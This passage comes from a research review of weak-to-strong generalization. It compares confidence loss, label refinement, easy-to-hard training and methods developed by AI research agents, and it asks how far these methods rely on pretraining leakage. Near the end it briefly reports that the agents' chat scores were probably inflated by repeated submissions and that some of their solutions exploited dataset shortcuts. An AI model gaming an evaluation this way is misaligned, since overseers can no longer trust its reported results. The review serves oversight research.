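If the supervisors are human, the student may have already learned their misconceptions from pretraining on human text. Its own answer would then match the mistaken label, and the confidence loss would reinforce the mistake. The confidence loss also provided almost none of its usual benefit when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer.

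*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) relies explicitly on the student's knowledge. Its method trains a model to estimate whether the student can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is favourable, the student trains on its own label; otherwise, it trains on the weak model's label. Developers need questions with known correct answers to build the estimator, and they must assume that it stays accurate on harder questions without known answers.

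### Having the student rewrite the labels

Another approach corrects the labels before training. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) put a few weakly labelled examples in a prompt, add a new question, and have the strong model answer it. They repeat this for every training question and then fine-tune the strong model on the new answers.

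In one experiment, stronger models learned to talk like a pirate from weak models' answers. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B, the weak model, replied in pirate style that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5-Turbo, after reading other pirate answers from Falcon-7B, also replied in pirate style but used its own knowledge to correctly name Paul Newman.

Their theory treats the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, each with a starting weight. The supervisor demonstrates one of these concepts imperfectly. After refinement, the student's error is at most roughly

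dσ² / n + Σ (p_k / p*) × e^(−mρ)

The first part shrinks as the number of refined labels, n, grows. It also depends on the number of input dimensions, d, and the noise in the answers, σ². The second part is the error from choosing the wrong concept. It compares the starting weight of each wrong concept, p_k, with that of the right one, p*, and shrinks as the number of examples in the prompt, m, grows. The rate ρ is lower for worse supervisors.

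The formula distinguishes a concept that is hard to elicit from one that is missing. If the right concept starts with a weight 100 times smaller, about 4.6/ρ more examples make up for it, because ln 100 ≈ 4.6. If the model lacks the concept, p* is zero and no number of examples is enough. On this account, weak labels can bring out latent knowledge even when it is not salient. The result depends on the model treating the examples in its prompt as independent, which the researchers admit is a strong assumption.

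They also compared refinement with two methods from the 2023 study. They could not change the loss function for OpenAI's models, so they approximated the confidence loss by giving the student every question twice, once with the supervisor's answer and once with the student's own. The table gives scores out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini on a short version of TruthfulQA, with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor and GPT-4o as the judge.

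| Method | Accuracy of content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Supervisor's and student's answers together | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Training on both sets of answers kept the student accurate but taught it little of the style. Training a model on its own answers preserves its knowledge, but also the behaviour that the supervision is meant to change.

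On math problems, plain training on weak answers often made the strong models worse. Refinement improved GPT-3.5-Turbo but did little for GPT-4o-mini. The problems came from GSM8K and MATH, both published in 2021, so both models may have trained on similar problems, and perhaps on these.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a less favourable conclusion about refinement in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They prove that both refinement and direct training on weak labels can leave errors that more data will not remove. The earlier theory assumed that the supervisor's mistakes never resemble one of the wrong concepts. Without this assumption, the strong model may misidentify the concept that the examples demonstrate. If it misidentifies the concept for 10% of the refined labels, the proportion stays at 10% even after collecting a million more.

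One proposed alternative, which is idealised, sorts the strong model's own answers into groups by concept, finds the group that best matches the weak supervisor's answers, and trains the strong model on that group. In a small persona experiment, the strong model learned the persona and stayed accurate. It never trained on the supervisor's answers, so it had no direct way to pick up their factual errors. But because it trained only on its own answers, the method works only if the model can already produce the desired behaviour. The method could also fail with human supervisors, because if one group contained the answers that people would give, that group might match their labels best.

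### Generative fine-tuning

Burns and colleagues improved reward modeling by first training the student to predict the text of unrated ChatGPT conversations, to make the task more salient. This method did not use the student's guesses about the labels. They cite an earlier finding that a language model trained on online reviews came to represent whether a review was positive, without sentiment labels. Combined with stopping training at the best point, which requires correct answers to identify, the extra training brought PGR to about 30 to 40%.

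Burns and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage is possible here too, because humans or stronger models may have written some of the responses. A student that learns to predict good responses learns something about what makes a response good, which is most of what a reward model needs.

The ceiling model received the same extra training, which removes some of the advantage from PGR but may not remove all of it, because correct ratings could have taught the ceiling model much of the same thing. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with responses from weaker models only. If PGR still rose, training on text about the subject would be enough to make the task more salient. If it did not, the original rise probably came from the good examples. The repeat experiment would also be closer to the future case, in which developers would have no text from anyone more capable than the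 student.

### Training only on easy questions

Developers could avoid weak labels by training the student only on questions that people can answer correctly. This removes the supervisor's errors but does not change the student's pretraining.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reported strong early results for training models on easy questions and testing them on hard ones. It covered science questions, mathematics problems and general knowledge, and mostly used human measures of difficulty such as school grade. On hard test questions, training on easy ones usually recovered 70 to 100% of the gap between the zero-shot baseline and a model trained on correctly labelled hard questions.

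In many of these tests, training meant putting eight or ten solved examples in a prompt. Ten elementary school questions cannot teach a model university physics, so the model must already have known most of it. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge from pretraining, however difficult that knowledge is. Their results support the elicitation argument, but they do not show that the method would work for knowledge that humans have never demonstrated.

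Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They based difficulty on the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The researchers sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, on a scale where a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. They fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank at more distant levels, where models sometimes did worse than they had without fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, models trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels, but their performance dropped quickly in the harder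 half.

The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Kordi and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, which may have had little left to elicit. They did not report results for training on the test level itself, so a gain near zero could mean that transfer failed or that there was nothing to gain. Some of their training sets were also tiny, with about 117 questions per level for one science dataset. Scores below the zero-shot baseline are harder to explain in these ways.

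Their measure of difficulty also had little connection with human measures on most datasets. The human measures are more relevant to supervision, which depends on which items people can label correctly. Kordi and colleagues add that they cannot rule out that the models saw test questions in pretraining, which could have inflated the scores.

The training method may matter too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems improved results on harder ones of the same kind with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. A form of reinforcement learning produced the largest gains.

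### What Anthropic's automated researchers found

In 2026, Anthropic set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong training, and they produced a wider range of methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents developed their methods on a chat task, choosing the better of two responses. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included pairs from two other datasets. The agents raised PGR from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97 in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

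Wen and colleagues, who ran the project, say they made sure that a model could not solve the datasets simply by memorising pretraining data. This precaution addresses the most direct form of leakage, but no filter on the test items could address the many discussions of good and bad answers in the pretraining data.

Their technical report describes five of the agents' methods. The table shows what each method used from the student besides ordinary training on weak labels.

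| Method | What it used from the student | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe and consistency search | A probe trained without labels, and how consistent its answers were when the two responses swapped places | 0.93 |
| Posterior labels | Its own preferences between the responses | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Its internal representations of the examples | 0.75 |
| Two-stage curriculum | Nothing | 0.68 |
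| Learnability weighting | How quickly it learned each label | 0.62 |

The posterior method combines weak labels with the student's own preferences, in four steps:

1. Prompt the untrained student to choose between the two responses, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it favours one.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, based on the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two agree.
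3. Combine the student's preference with the weak label, giving more weight to the label where the supervisor seems more reliable.
4. Train the student on the combined labels, use its new predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat once.

Suppose the student gives response A a 70% chance of being better, while the supervisor chooses B and is right on about 60% of similar examples. The combined probability of A is

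(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

so the method overrules the supervisor. If the supervisor were right 80% of the time, the figure would be 0.37 and the label would stay B. If the student had no preference, it would be 0.4 with the original supervisor, which is just the weak label with its estimated reliability attached. The method can therefore correct a label only where the student already leans the other way.

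This seems to be why the method gained only half a point, within the noise, in the trial on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues report that the base model's preferences on the trial's data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, since they only had the model choose A or B in a single token. Letting the model reason first, or comparing the probabilities it gives to the full responses, might have produced a stronger signal. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it used the posterior method, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment.

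A test on other tasks gives a similar result. One of the agents' two best chat methods relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on judging solutions to math problems but made results worse on judging code, where those predictions were much less accurate. This is the most direct evidence that a correction can fail when the student's zero-shot predictions are poor, but it comes from only one method on two tasks that differ in many other ways.

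The agents could submit predictions for scoring any number of times, so their scores on the chat task are probably somewhat too high. Some of their solutions on other tasks also exploited shortcuts in the datasets.

### Corrections that do not need the student's first guess

The two-stage curriculum in the table is evidence that reducing imitation does not depend entirely on what pretraining supplied. It trains the student first on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It does not use the student's own answers, yet it scored 0.68, about three times the best human-tuned score. The student may still have needed its pretraining to learn from the labels.

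Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20% of weak labels on which the supervisor was most confident. This improved results when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70 to 80%. *Trust Functions* trains a network to predict which of the supervisor's labels are reliable, then trains the student only on the labels that the network rates highest. This filter doesn't need the student's guesses, but it does need examples on which someone knows whether the supervisor was right, and developers would lack these for work that no one can check.

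*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) explains how a student could learn a difficult pattern without already using it to answer. For example, a supervisor might identify complaints by looking for the word "refund". It correctly labels sarcastic complaints that contain the word, and a student that can detect sarcasm learns from them that sarcasm often signals a complaint. The student can then recognise sarcastic complaints that don't contain the word, which the supervisor gets wrong.

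The number of examples containing both patterns limits how much the student can learn this way. Shin and colleagues found experimentally that gains tracked the share of such examples in the data. The student must be able to represent the difficult pattern, but it doesn't need prior demonstrations of the task. This is a reason to think weak labels could elicit latent knowledge, provided the work people can judge shares enough features with the work they can't.

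### How to test the dependence

These results suggest that the strongest corrections for imitation depend partly on pretraining leakage, but none of the experiments varied both the correction and the student's pretraining data. The corrections that use the student's answers work only if those answers are good, but a model could learn to give good answers through reinforcement learning or from data that contains no human demonstrations.

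Exposure to a task in pretraining does not ensure that weak supervision will help. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games by players rated 1,800 or higher, so the students in the 2023 chess experiments had seen a lot of strong play. Yet Burns and colleagues found that some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models with no fine-tuning.

Researchers could test this directly by adding the confidence loss to the experiment with two copies of a model, one of them pretrained without demonstrations of the task. Suppose the loss raises PGR from 0.25 to 0.80 in the ordinary copy. If it raised PGR from 0.20 to 0.70 in the other copy, the correction would be largely independent of leakage, and the inference would be wrong. An increase to only 0.25 would mean that most of the loss's benefit depends on the demonstrations that this copy lacked.

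The image experiment with DINO would make the test easier to run, since those students never saw a label in pretraining. Burns and colleagues report results for them only with plain training on AlexNet's labels. A large further gain from adding the confidence loss would be evidence against the dependence on pretraining, at least for images. A stricter test would also make the supervisor's errors easy to learn, because a future student may easily predict its supervisor's answers but struggle to find the correct ones.
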